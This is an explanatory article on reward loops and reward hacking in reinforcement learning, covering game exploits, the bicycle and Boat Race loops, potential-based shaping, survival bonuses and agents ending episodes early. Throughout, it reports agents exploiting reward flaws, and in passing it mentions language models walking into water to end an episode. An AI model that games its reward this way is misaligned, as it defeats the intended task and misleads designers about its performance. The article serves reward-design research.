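Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that tells the learner an episode has ended. Most agents treat the end of a game as the end of all reward, but these agents treated it as an ordinary step followed by a new game. In other games they learned to avoid dying, because dying took them back to the beginning, which they had seen many times and could predict well. This probably also explains the rallies, since a ball in play is harder to predict than another serve.

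Burda and colleagues present the rallies as a success, because the agent had learned to play Pong without a teacher. It would be a stretch to call them a fault, since the usual score is not a useful measure when one agent plays both sides. The rallies are also not quite a reward loop. A rally that repeated exactly would soon become predictable and stop earning reward, so the agent has to keep finding variations.

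Randomness removes this safeguard, because no amount of learning makes a random event predictable. Burda and colleagues showed this in a maze of nine rooms, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in addition to its curiosity reward. They added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. The model could not predict the next channel, so the agent could keep earning curiosity reward by switching. Agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly with the television in the maze, though some reached it consistently after enough training. The researchers built this test because they had not seen the problem in their games.

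### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Few recorded loops in game-playing or robot-simulation agents date from 2025 or 2026. The best-known simulator case, an agent that learned to ride a bicycle in circles, is much older. One recent example is a Pokémon Red agent that paced between two tiles to collect small rewards for moving.

In the treasure room of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can repeat a certain sequence of actions indefinitely, collecting 1,000 points each time without moving on to the next level. The exploit is well known, and Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) still had to guard against it in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*.

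The system first explores the game with a tree search instead of a trained policy. It runs many copies of the game at once, each making random moves for a few steps. It then replaces the dead copies with duplicates of the surviving copy that has the highest score so far, using unfamiliarity to break ties. A copy that finds an endless supply of points will eventually have the highest score, and the search will keep duplicating it, so a loop can take over even without a trained policy.

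In a second stage, Mhammedi and Cohan train a policy on what the search found, starting near the end and working backwards as Salimans and Chen did. When they evaluate this policy, they discard any run that contains 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. Thirty such rewards total 30,000 points, and their search averaged about 98,000 after 400 million frames, so even a short stay in the loop could noticeably inflate a result. The filter keeps looping runs from making one version of the policy look better than another, but it does not change the reward the policy receives in training.

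An appendix to a paper about exploration describes the exploit in one short paragraph. Researchers who know about an exploit can filter it out without writing about it at length, so the small number of recent recorded cases is weak evidence that loops have become rare.

### When the score is the goal

An agent that loops to maximise its score has arguably played correctly, because it was asked only to maximise the score. Some of the researchers involved would accept at least part of this argument. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), which first announced the agent that used the key, describes the game's score as "what we care about". The researchers preferred rewarding the score to having the agent copy a human, partly because the agent could then find solutions that the human had not considered. Chrabaszcz and colleagues list the discovery of exploits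 and bugs among their paper's contributions. Krakovna and colleagues call it a good sign when an agent finds a loophole in a game used only to test learning algorithms.

However, a score is often useful only as a measure of something else. OpenAI had put CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. Because an agent can get a high score by circling in a lagoon, the score is a poor way to compare how well algorithms race.

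The same problem affects the Q\*bert results. After the longer training period, the best Q\*bert agent from the evolution strategy averaged 263,242 points, and the best from a rival method that Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested averaged 12,775. The first average depends on a bug that most of the test runs failed to trigger, so the difference doesn't show that the evolution strategy plays Q\*bert about 20 times as well.

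Researchers' decisions not to count some points also weigh against the objection. The runs that scored up to 804,900 in Montezuma's Revenge would have been the best results in the paper if the score had been the goal, yet the researchers excluded them. Mhammedi and Cohan do the same with the treasure room.

The objection does not apply to the Road Runner agent, because its loop is a poor way to score. An agent that had mastered Level 2 would score higher without replaying Level 1, so this agent falls short even by the measure it was trained on.

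Krakovna and colleagues argue that this problem can also occur in the real world, even though it has no emulator to break, because the underlying cause is a false assumption by the designer and real tasks involve such assumptions too. For example, the designer of a traffic management system might assume that the software controlling the roads has no bugs or security holes, when it has some that a capable enough agent could exploit.

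The objection is right that the learning algorithm is not to blame when looping gives the highest return. It is a weaker defence of the result, because whether the result is acceptable depends on what people wanted the score to measure, and that is not always clear. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block near one end and a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo, which surprised human experts, near the other. They concede that there is no objective way to tell unwanted solutions from welcome ones. The key in Montezuma's Revenge falls in between, since the people who trained the agent first described its reappearance as a flaw in the emulator and later as a feature of the game.

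## Progress rewards that can be earned twice

Designers often create a reward loop by rewarding each step towards the goal without penalizing steps away from it. The agent can then move back and earn the same reward again. This is probably the most common source of loops in hand-written rewards.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) presentation slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they at first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal "but did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, and they noted that the reward function rewarded this behaviour.

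Suppose the reward is 1 for every metre the bicycle gets closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer during half of each lap and moves back during the other half. A lap is about 188 metres long, so circling earns about 0.32 per metre ridden, whatever the size of the circle. Riding straight to the goal earns 1 per metre but ends after 1,000 metres. Without discounting or a separate reward for arriving, the circling bicycle has earned more after about 17 laps.

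With discounting, the better policy depends on the discount factor. If the bicycle covers one metre per step, riding straight is better than circling for any discount factor below about 0.9996. An agent that circles with a discount factor in that range has failed to learn the best policy, perhaps because steering straight while balancing is hard and circling earns enough reward that the agent tries little else. Randløv and Alstrøm were right that their reward function rewarded circling, whether or not circling was the best policy.

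Some later accounts give a different cause. In lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the designer adds a reward for balancing, which may add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. The agent may then ride in circles if turning towards the goal is risky. That would be a different fault, and penalizing steps away from the goal would not remove it, because the balancing reward accumulates whichever way the bicycle travels. Randløv and Alstrøm's own account is better evidence of what happened in their experiments.

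The Brown University slides also describe a soccer robot meant to score goals. Its designer adds a reward for getting the ball, and the rewards for touching it add up to more than the reward for scoring. The example is a warning, and the slides include no measurements. With hypothetical numbers, if a touch is worth a hundredth of a goal, a robot that can touch the ball 200 times in the time it needs to score once earns twice as much by touching it.

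### Boat Race

Boat Race, one of the test worlds built by Leike and colleagues, is a small model of the loop in CoastRunners. The agent is supposed to sail clockwise round a track on a grid. It gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and loses the usual 1 point on each of the episode's 100 steps. The hidden performance function measures the boat's clockwise motion minus its anticlockwise motion.

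An agent that steps forward onto an arrow tile gets 3 − 1 = 2, and stepping back off it costs 1. Going back and forth therefore earns 1 every two steps, or 50 in an episode. According to Leike and colleagues, the agent would earn the same amount by sailing round the track. The two totals match only if half the tiles on the track are arrows. For example, a lap of eight tiles with four arrows earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4, which is also 0.5 per step. If arrows and plain tiles alternate, the agent receives 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on either way, so no discount factor favours one behaviour over the other.

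In 2017, Leike and colleagues trained two recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each with 20 random seeds, and removed the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to go back and forth instead of completing the race, which earned a high reward but a low score on the performance function. Researchers have since tried language models on the same task.

The bicycle's reward could make circling the best policy, whereas in Boat Race the loop earns only as much as the intended behaviour. The agents probably learned to go back and forth because this involves only two tiles, so an agent that starts with random moves will come across it long before it completes a lap. Even a small bonus for each lap would have made completing laps the better policy, though the algorithms might still have got stuck in the loop.

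### Paying for the change in a score

A designer can remove the loop by subtracting, for each step back, exactly the reward given for the step forward. Potential-based shaping does this by giving every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states closer to the goal. The extra reward for a move from s to s′ is the change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Klassen illustrates this with four states in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each move along the row earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every forward move. A forward move then earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so each round trip between two states gains 1. Rewards are not discounted, so the agent can eventually collect more this way than any goal reward would give it.

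Suppose the designer instead gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back loses 4. Going back and forth once loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

The same cancellation happens on a path of any length. If the agent visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the extra rewards are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

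Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. On a closed path, sₙ is the same state as s₀, so the whole sum is zero. If the bicycle's potential is the negative of its distance from the goal, then on a lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres it earns 60 while moving towards the goal and loses 60 while moving away.

Some current benchmarks use signed progress rewards. In the *Goal* tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, a set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, the progress reward is the decrease in distance to the goal since the previous step, multiplied by a constant, so moving away from the goal gives a negative reward.

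Boat Race needs more care because the designer wants the agent to go in a circle. A full lap ends on the tile where it started, so a potential that depends only on the boat's position gives no net reward for laps either. The designer can add the number of laps to the state and let the potential rise with total clockwise progress. The agent then gets 3 for entering an arrow tile clockwise and loses 3 for backing off it. Going back and forth loses 2 every two steps, while a lap of eight tiles still earns 4.

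### Why only potentials cancel on every loop

In *ViStep-RL*, a paper on training agents that work with images, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove that no other kind of progress reward adds up to zero on every loop. They measure progress as a number from 0 to 1 and write F(x, y) for the reward when progress goes from x to y. Suppose F adds up to zero on every sequence that ends at the level where it started.

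1. Define h(x) as F(0, x), the reward for going from no progress to x. Staying at 0 is a loop, so F(0, 0) = 0.
2. Going from 0 to x and back is a loop, so h(x) + F(x, 0) = 0, and therefore F(x, 0) = −h(x).
3. Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 is a loop, so h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0.

Rearranging the last line gives F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x), so F is the change in the potential h. The potential can differ from progress, for example by rising faster near the end of the task.

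The proof assumes that progress can jump from any level to any other. In many tasks, some moves can't be undone, so they can't be part of a loop. For example, a reward for knocking down a target that stays down can't create an infinite reward loop, whether or not the designer derives it from a potential.

A designer who only wants to prevent a net gain also has more freedom than the theorem implies, because an agent has no more reason to repeat a loop that loses reward than one that earns nothing. The designer could, for example, subtract 2 for every step back and add 1 for every step forward. But the agent would then lose reward whenever the best route required it to go back for a while, and it might choose a worse route to avoid the loss.

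### Discounting and the invariance theorem

If later rewards count for less, a plain change in potential no longer cancels exactly. An agent that gains 10 and loses 10 one step later has a net gain of 1 at γ = 0.9, because the loss counts as 9. The discounted form corrects for this by setting the extra reward to

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With potentials of 0 and 10, moving up now earns 9 and moving down costs 10, which counts as 9 one step later. More generally, the discounted sum over n steps is

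γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, with potentials that stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks towards zero and leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy, whether the agent heads for the goal or goes round in circles, and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding potential-based rewards preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the reward except multiplying all rewards by a positive number may lead to a suboptimal policy. They trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that are not potential-based.

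Klassen points out that the shift of −Φ(s₀) applies to every policy, not just the optimal one. A policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is therefore also nearly optimal for the original reward. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

A designer who knows the task in detail can safely change the reward in more ways than Ng and colleagues allow. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. In the earlier race example, with γ = 0.99, the designer could double the reward for each circuit without changing the best choice at the start, although this extra reward does not come from a potential. The theorem of Ng and colleagues is useful when the designer does not know the task well enough to do this calculation.

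Safety-Gymnasium's formula has no γ in front of the new distance, and many hand-written progress rewards have the same form. The difference is easy to work out:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The plain change therefore equals the discounted form plus a small reward for the potential on every step. This extra term can change which policy is best, so the theorem no longer applies. But it cannot create a large loop, because the discounted total of the plain changes never exceeds the highest potential minus the starting potential.

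### Choosing a potential

Even a correct potential can mislead an agent while it is learning. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the bicycle's potential is again minus its distance to the goal. At 1,000 metres, standing still earns 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 on every step, and riding one metre closer earns 10.99. Standing still looks like a reward loop, and the cycle check described earlier would report it as one because the check ignores discounting. Standing still forever adds 1,000 to the discounted return, but riding to the goal also adds 1,000 if the goal has a potential of 0. Neither policy gains an advantage, but the agent receives a large reward for doing nothing and has to learn from the small difference between 10 and 10.99.

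Adding 1,000 to every potential before the goal creates the opposite problem. Standing still at the start now earns nothing, and moving forward earns 0.99. But halfway to the goal the potential is 500, and moving one metre closer gives 0.99 × 501 − 500 = −4.01. With one-metre steps, progress earns a positive reward only while the potential is below 99. The agent gets a confusing signal on the way, but the best policy is still to ride to the goal, provided that the goal's own potential is 0.

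According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. The shaped task then has an optimal value of zero everywhere, which makes learning easy. Nobody who needs to train an agent knows these values, but a rough estimate can help. In one of the gridworlds on the slides, every step gives a reward of -1, and a move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. The agent can make about 0.8 steps of progress per move on average, so the potential is minus the number of cells to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another gridworld, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rises with each flag collected. The state records which flags the agent already has, so walking over the same flag again earns nothing.

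Wiewiora explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* why the choice of potential affects learning but not the final result. Several common algorithms keep a Q-value for each state and action, which is an estimate of the return from taking that action in that state. Wiewiora proves that a learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates as a learner that receives the shaping rewards. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at how good each state is, and learning takes longer when the guess is poor because experience has to correct it.

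For the soccer robot, the designer could assign a higher potential to states in which the robot has the ball. Getting the ball would earn a bonus, and losing it would bring an equal penalty, apart from discounting. A robot that kicks the ball towards the goal would receive this penalty just before it scores, but the penalty only cancels the bonus for getting the ball, so the reward for scoring still decides which policy is best.

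### Rewarding the level or the change

Chen and colleagues compared rewarding an agent for making progress with rewarding it for progress it had already made. Their agents are models that process images and text, and each task requires a series of steps, such as reading the text in several pictures and later identifying the picture that contained a certain word. The agent sees one picture at a time and has to store what it will need. A program divides the task into subgoals and checks after every action which of them the agent has met with valid evidence. Progress is the share of subgoals verified, with partial credit for finding stored records.

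In the main method, the reward for each action is the change in progress minus a penalty for errors, so an agent that loses a piece of evidence and finds it again gains nothing overall. In the alternative, called the cumulative reward, the agent receives its current level of progress at every step, so it keeps being rewarded for the same subgoal.

Suppose a task has five equal subgoals, the last of which is giving the answer, and a run lasts ten steps. One agent meets the first four subgoals on step 1 and then does nothing, so it receives a cumulative reward of 0.8 at every step, for a total of 8. Another makes steady progress and finishes on step 10, for a total of 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5. The agent that never answers gets the higher total, and the gap grows with the length of the run. Rewarding the change in progress instead gives the first agent a total of 0.8 and the second a total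 of 1.

The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen2.5-VL. Chen and colleagues trained each variant with the same budget and tested it on the same 500 episodes, then on 200 more they had chosen without looking at any model's answers. An episode counted as strictly complete only if the agent met every subgoal, including the answer.

| Reward during training | Strict completion, 500 episodes | Subgoals verified, 500 episodes | Strict completion, 200 episodes |
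|---|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 51.8% | 15.5% |
| Level of progress at every step | 22.6% | 49.4% | 12.0% |
| No progress reward | 23.8% | 54.1% | 12.5% |

The 3.2-point gap between the first two rows has a 95% interval of 1.0 to 5.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of test episodes alone. Rewarding the level did slightly worse than giving no progress reward, which left the agent with only a penalty for errors, including wrong answers. Rewarding changes did better than giving no progress reward by only 2 points, or 10 episodes out of 500. An interval of similar width around that difference would include zero, and the agent without a progress reward verified the largest share of subgoals.

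Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to agents earning rewards repeatedly under the cumulative reward. This fits the theory, but the figures are completion rates, which cannot show whether agents stalled or went in circles. The cumulative reward also gives much larger totals, which could affect training in other ways.

The guarantee applies to the sum of rewards over a whole run, but training adjusted individual actions. For the 3-billion-parameter model, each update used at most two actions per run, weighted partly by how they compared with other actions at a similar stage. An update could therefore use an action that regains lost evidence but leave out the action that lost it.

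Rewarding changes in the score also limits the effect of mistakes by the program that checks progress. If each score is off by at most 0.1, the total reward over a run is off by at most 0.2, because the intermediate scores cancel and only the first and last remain. Under the cumulative reward, the errors can add up to 3.2 over 32 steps, the maximum number of actions in the main tests.

### Loops in the task's own reward

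Potential-based shaping prevents the added rewards from creating a loop, but it cannot remove a loop that was already in the original reward. It shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so a looping policy that was optimal before shaping remains optimal.

In the race, at γ = 0.999, looping forever returns 99.6 and finishing returns 95.2. Suppose the designer adds a potential equal to minus the number of steps left to the finish, which is −50 at the start. Both returns rise by 50, to 149.6 and 145.2, so looping still has the higher return. The potential makes the finish easier to find, so it may help an agent that loops only because it has never reached the finish, but an agent that has found both will return to the loop.

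A potential-based bonus for progress along the course would therefore not have been enough to stop the boat in CoastRunners from looping. The designer would have had to remove the points for targets or make them potential-based too. A larger bonus that is not potential-based could outweigh the points for targets, but the theorem would then no longer rule out new loops.

### Potentials at the end of an episode

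The argument that shaping treats all policies alike works only if the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), vanishes. If the episode ends after n steps and the shaping rewards stop, this term remains, and its value depends on where and when the agent finishes.

A negative potential at the finish can make an agent loop. At γ = 0.99, finishing the race is worth 61.1 and looping is worth 9.6, so the best policy is to finish. Suppose the designer gives the finish a potential of −100. An agent that finishes after 50 steps gets an extra 0.99⁵⁰ × (−100) = −60.5, which reduces its return to 0.6. An agent that loops forever never receives this penalty, so looping is now better. Shaping also subtracts the starting state's potential, Φ(s₀), from both returns, which doesn't change the comparison. Looping becomes the better policy when the finish's potential is below about −85.

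Without discounting, each extra reward is the change in potential, so subtracting 100 from every potential changes nothing. With discounting, the same subtraction raises the reward on every step, by 1 at γ = 0.99, and an agent that never finishes collects this increase for longer.

The remedy is to treat every termination as a state with a potential of 0. Klassen includes this condition for tasks without discounting, and the race calculation shows why it also matters with discounting. The last step then gives an extra reward of −Φ(s), where s is the state just before the end. In Klassen's row of four states, the agent would get 100 − 9 = 91 for reaching the goal, because it gives back the 9 it gained on the way. An agent that fails just before the goal also has to give back what it gained, because shaping is supposed to guide the search and should not count towards the final result.

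At a truncation the final state keeps its potential, just as its value estimate stays in the update target.

Chen and colleagues deliberately leave the final potential in place. Their agents get no separate reward for completing the task, and setting the final potential to 0 would cancel all the reward for progress. Without discounting, the return is the final level of progress minus the starting level and any penalties for errors, so the method is safe from loops. They prove separately that an agent gets the maximum return of 1 only if it completes every subgoal without errors. That result, rather than the theorem on optimal policies, is why the method leads to the right behaviour.

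### Paying only for a new best

Some tasks require the agent to move away from the goal for a while. In a platform game such as Sonic the Hedgehog, the player may have to run left to get past an obstacle on the right. With a signed progress reward, the agent loses reward during this detour and regains it when it moves right again.

Suppose the agent must go back 40 steps before it can go forward 140, and the reward is 1 for each step forward and −1 for each step back. Without discounting, the detour earns 100. At γ = 0.99 it is still worth about 17, but at γ = 0.95 it is worth about −15, so the agent does better by standing still.

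The designer can instead reward the agent only when it gets further than it has before in the episode. In the example, the agent goes back 40 steps and then returns to where it was, so the first 80 steps earn nothing. Each of the next 100 earns 1. Even at γ = 0.95, this route is worth a little more than standing still. Going back and forth earns nothing after the first time, and the total reward cannot exceed the distance from the start to the end of the level.

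The drawback is that the reward now depends on the agent's history. An agent at a given point gets a reward for its next step forward if it has never been further, and nothing if it has. Unless the state includes the best position so far, the agent cannot tell these situations apart, and its value estimates will average over them. If the state does include it, the reward is again a change in potential, except that this potential can only rise.

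With a reward for new bests, an agent also loses no reward by moving back from its furthest point, whereas a signed reward would penalize it. The signed reward therefore suits tasks in which the agent's final position matters, while the new-best reward suits tasks with detours, as long as something else gives the agent a reason to finish.

### Praise from human trainers

People who train an agent by hand can create the same kind of loop as Randløv and Alstrøm did. A trainer who praises every good step but does not always object to a bad one gives the agent a net gain for going back and forth. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) uses the term "human reward" for the approval and disapproval that live trainers give and the system converts into numbers. The paper reports that a physical robot learned several behaviours from such feedback.

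Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each step towards a goal 19 steps away, the distance in Knox and Stone's main experiments. For steps away from the goal, the trainer gives −1 half the time and otherwise nothing, an average of −0.5. Reaching the goal ends the episode. At γ = 0.95, walking straight to the goal returns about 12.5, and going back and forth forever returns about 5.4. At γ = 0.99, the figures are about 17.4 and 25.4, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

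This matches Knox and Stone's finding that performance fell sharply at high discount factors when reaching the goal ended the episode. An agent with γ = 0 has no extra incentive to loop, but it needs the trainer's guidance at every step and cannot work out a route to a distant goal on its own.

A trainer could in principle avoid the loop by taking back the praise for a step whenever the agent undoes it. The trainer would have to track which steps had been praised, and people who reward more than they punish are unlikely to do this consistently. The designer could instead ask the trainer to score states and use the scores as potentials. The agent would then gain nothing from a loop even if the scores were inaccurate, as long as each state always kept the same score and the end of the episode had a potential of 0. The task would still need a separate reward for reaching the goal, because the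 scores alone would give the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another.

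## Success and failure states

A signed progress reward cannot remove a loop from the task's own reward, but ending the episode sometimes can. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) treats the end of an episode as a move into an "absorbing state", which the agent can never leave and where every step earns 0. Ending the episode at a success or failure state therefore sets all later reward to 0, whatever the agent could otherwise have earned.

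Ending the episode at a success or failure state breaks a loop only if the loop passes through that state. The Road Runner agent died on every repeat, so ending the episode at the first death would have stopped the loop. In the race, ending the episode at a buoy on the circuit would limit the agent to a single reward of 1, unless it could steer round the buoy and still collect the reward.

The finish line is not on the circuit, so making it a success state does not stop the agent from looping for reward. The agent also stops collecting reward once it succeeds. At γ = 0.9999, an agent one step from the finish gets a reward of 100 for crossing the line. If it can get back to the circuit in 49 steps, turning back gives a discounted return of about 995.

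A failure state can discourage a loop even if the loop only sometimes leads to it. Suppose each circuit earns a reward of 1, finishing earns 100, and each circuit has a probability q of a crash that ends the episode with no further reward. Without discounting, finishing at once returns 100, and doing one more circuit first returns (1 − q) × 101 on average. The extra circuit is worthwhile only if q is below 1/101, or about 1%. In CoastRunners, the boat's crashes did not end its run.

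### Adding a constant to every reward

Whether an agent gains or loses by ending an episode depends on the rewards it would otherwise have received. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, work out when adding a constant to every reward changes the best policy. Without discounting, adding c to the reward at every step of a T-step episode adds cT to its return. If all episodes from a given state have the same length, every return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. If the agent can influence when the episode ends, a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter ones.

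In one example, an agent on a grid gets −1 on every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to every reward turns the −1 into +1, and every optimal policy then avoids the goal.

The same holds with discounting. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) includes a proof that, in a task that never ends, adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises the value of every state by c and leaves the agent's preferences between actions unchanged. At γ = 0.99, an extra 0.1 per step adds 10 to every value. But an agent that finishes after 50 steps collects only 3.95 of that 10. The designer can make up the difference by adding 9.9 to the reward for finishing, which is what 0.1 per step would have been worth from then on. After discounting, the 9.9 is worth 6.05 at the start, which brings the total to 10.

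*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reaches a similar result for a very general theoretical agent, which seeks "death" if its rewards are negative and avoids it if they are positive.

A reward learned from human comparisons can contain an unintended constant. People usually compare two short clips of equal length, and the standard method assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Adding a constant changes both totals equally, so it cannot be detected from the comparisons. In a task that can end early, two learned rewards may fit the data equally well even though one leads the agent to the goal and the other keeps it away. Knox and colleagues found that the standard method performed catastrophically on gridworlds of this kind unless they added a fix. They suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often give every episode the same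 length.

### How large a step cost can be

A designer can make a loop reduce total reward by subtracting a large enough constant c from the reward at every step. Suppose there is no discounting, and a round of the loop takes k steps and originally gave a reward of r. The round now gives r − ck, which is negative if c is greater than r/k.

The cost also gives the agent a reason to end the episode soon, and failing may be the quickest way. Reaching the goal returns R_goal − c × d_goal, where d_goal is the number of steps to the goal. Failing returns R_fail − c × d_fail. If failure is closer than the goal, the agent does better to head for the goal only if c is small enough. Together, the two conditions are

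r/k < c < (R_goal − R_fail) / (d_goal − d_fail)

In the race, the lower limit is 0.1. Suppose the agent can also crash after 5 steps for a reward of 0, while finishing still takes 50 steps. The upper limit is then 100/45, or about 2.2, so the designer has a wide range of values to choose from.

If the finish is 2,000 steps away, the upper limit on the step penalty falls to 100/1,995, or about 0.05, while the lower limit is still 0.1. No constant penalty works, because any penalty large enough to stop the circling also makes crashing at once better than finishing. The designer would have to make the rewards for finishing and crashing differ by at least 199.5, for example by raising the reward for finishing to 200.

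Discounting changes the limits on the step penalty but doesn't remove the problem. At γ = 0.999, with the finish 50 steps away, a penalty of 0.005 per step is enough to stop the circling, because circling was only slightly better than finishing and the circling agent incurs the penalty forever. With the finish 2,000 steps away, no penalty works, because it would have to be above 0.64 to stop the circling and below 0.016 to prevent a deliberate crash.

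The upper limit also assumes that an agent heading for the goal always reaches it. If it succeeds with probability p, and its failed attempts take just as long, the limit without discounting is multiplied by p. With a penalty just above 0.1 and the finish 50 steps away, an agent that succeeds in fewer than 4.5% of its attempts does better by crashing immediately. Almost every agent starts out below that rate, so it may learn to crash before it learns to race, even though the penalty is within the range for a trained agent.

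A heavier penalty for crashing raises the upper limit but may make the agent avoid the task. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 per step and a penalty of 100 for crashing, standing still forever gives a return of −10. If failed attempts end in a crash after 50 steps, standing still is better than trying whenever more than about 55% of attempts fail.

Knox and colleagues used a reward with a step cost exactly at the lower limit. In their delivery game, a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid on which ordinary road costs 1 per step and brick costs 2. Some cells hold a coin worth 1, which the van can collect on every visit. At best the coin cancels the cost of the road, so driving back and forth between coins gains nothing. Reaching the destination ends the episode with a reward of 50, and hitting a sheep ends it with −50. Even if the destination is 17 steps further away than a sheep, the upper limit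 on the step cost is about 5.9. On their map, the best return from every starting cell requires reaching the destination.

### Standing still to stay alive

Many simulated walking tasks give a constant reward, called a survival bonus, on every step until the robot falls. Standing still is therefore a reward loop with a single state.

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) describes the effect of a survival bonus in Humanoid-v1, a task in which a simulated human body learns to move forward. The bonus was 5 per step, so a body that stood still for the full 1,000 steps earned 5,000 minus a small penalty for effort. The paper's algorithm, which makes random changes to the policy and keeps moving in directions that raise the total reward, found policies that stood still. It also found walking policies that earned more, averaging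 over 11,500. But an agent that is learning to walk falls often, and it loses the remaining bonuses each time it falls early.

They subtracted the bonus during training and kept it for the final evaluation. They also criticised earlier papers for counting Humanoid-v1 as learned at a return of 2,500 or 5,280, because an agent can exceed the first figure and come close to the second without taking a step. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the same problem and remedy for a later version of the task.

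Removing the bonus does not always help. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for a simulated two-legged walker trained with TD3, an algorithm that bootstraps its value estimates. Agents trained with a bonus of 1 did best by a significant margin when tested without a bonus. Those trained with no bonus tended to fall forward, and those trained with a bonus of 5 stood still. The two studies used different algorithms and simulators, so it's hard to tell which difference matters. A designer probably has to tune the bonus for each combination of algorithm and simulator.

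Another option is to penalize the agent for standing still. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of solutions to a competition, includes one account of agents that were "satisfied with standing still" because the penalty for not moving was very low. These competitors multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped it at 12, so that standing still gave a reward slightly below 0 and moving at the correct speed gave a reward of 10.

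The problem still comes up in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), where a robot has to cross difficult terrain at a commanded speed. When its only reward for movement was for matching that speed, the robot stayed cautious and never crossed, presumably because trying meant risking a fall. The researchers added a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the command, so that a rough attempt earns more reward than no attempt.

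A survival bonus can also fail because one threshold is wrong. *PhySA* (2026) reports an attempt to train a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a bonus copied from a taller simulated body. The bonus required a height of at least 1.1 metres, but the G1 is 0.793 metres tall, so it could never qualify and received −10 on every step instead. Scaling the threshold to 0.61 metres fixed the reward, but the method's main benefit, smoother movement, still did not appear on this robot.

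### Ending early to escape costs

When rewards are mostly negative, an agent may end the episode on purpose. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a simulated pendulum that has to balance upright. The cost on each step is the square of the pendulum's angle from vertical plus the square of the force applied. If the episode ends when the pendulum tips too far, letting it fall looks like a good solution because no more costs follow. A survival bonus removes this false solution. So does turning each cost x into a reward of e^(−x), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the cost grows and is never negative.

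*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting two pillars and lost reward at each step. In preliminary runs, hitting a pillar ended the episode, and agents trained without an extra safety term ended up colliding in every episode. Hao then let episodes continue after a collision and penalized the collision instead. Language models have also walked into water to end an episode.

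A step cost can also affect how an agent completes a task, as it did with the arm. A penalty for collisions alone gave the arm no reason to keep its distance from the pillars, and the step cost rewarded the shortest route, so the trained arm passed within 9.6 mm of them. When Hao made the pillars thicker without retraining the arm, the rate of safe success fell below 10% for the thickest pillars. Adding a penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar made the path about 19% longer, but it increased the smallest gap to 47.9 mm and kept safe success above 88%. Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 to 50 had this effect in only one or two of ten runs.

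Hao's reward also includes a one-sided progress term like the one in the bicycle experiment. But the arm loses reward on every step in proportion to its distance from the target, which penalizes staying away.

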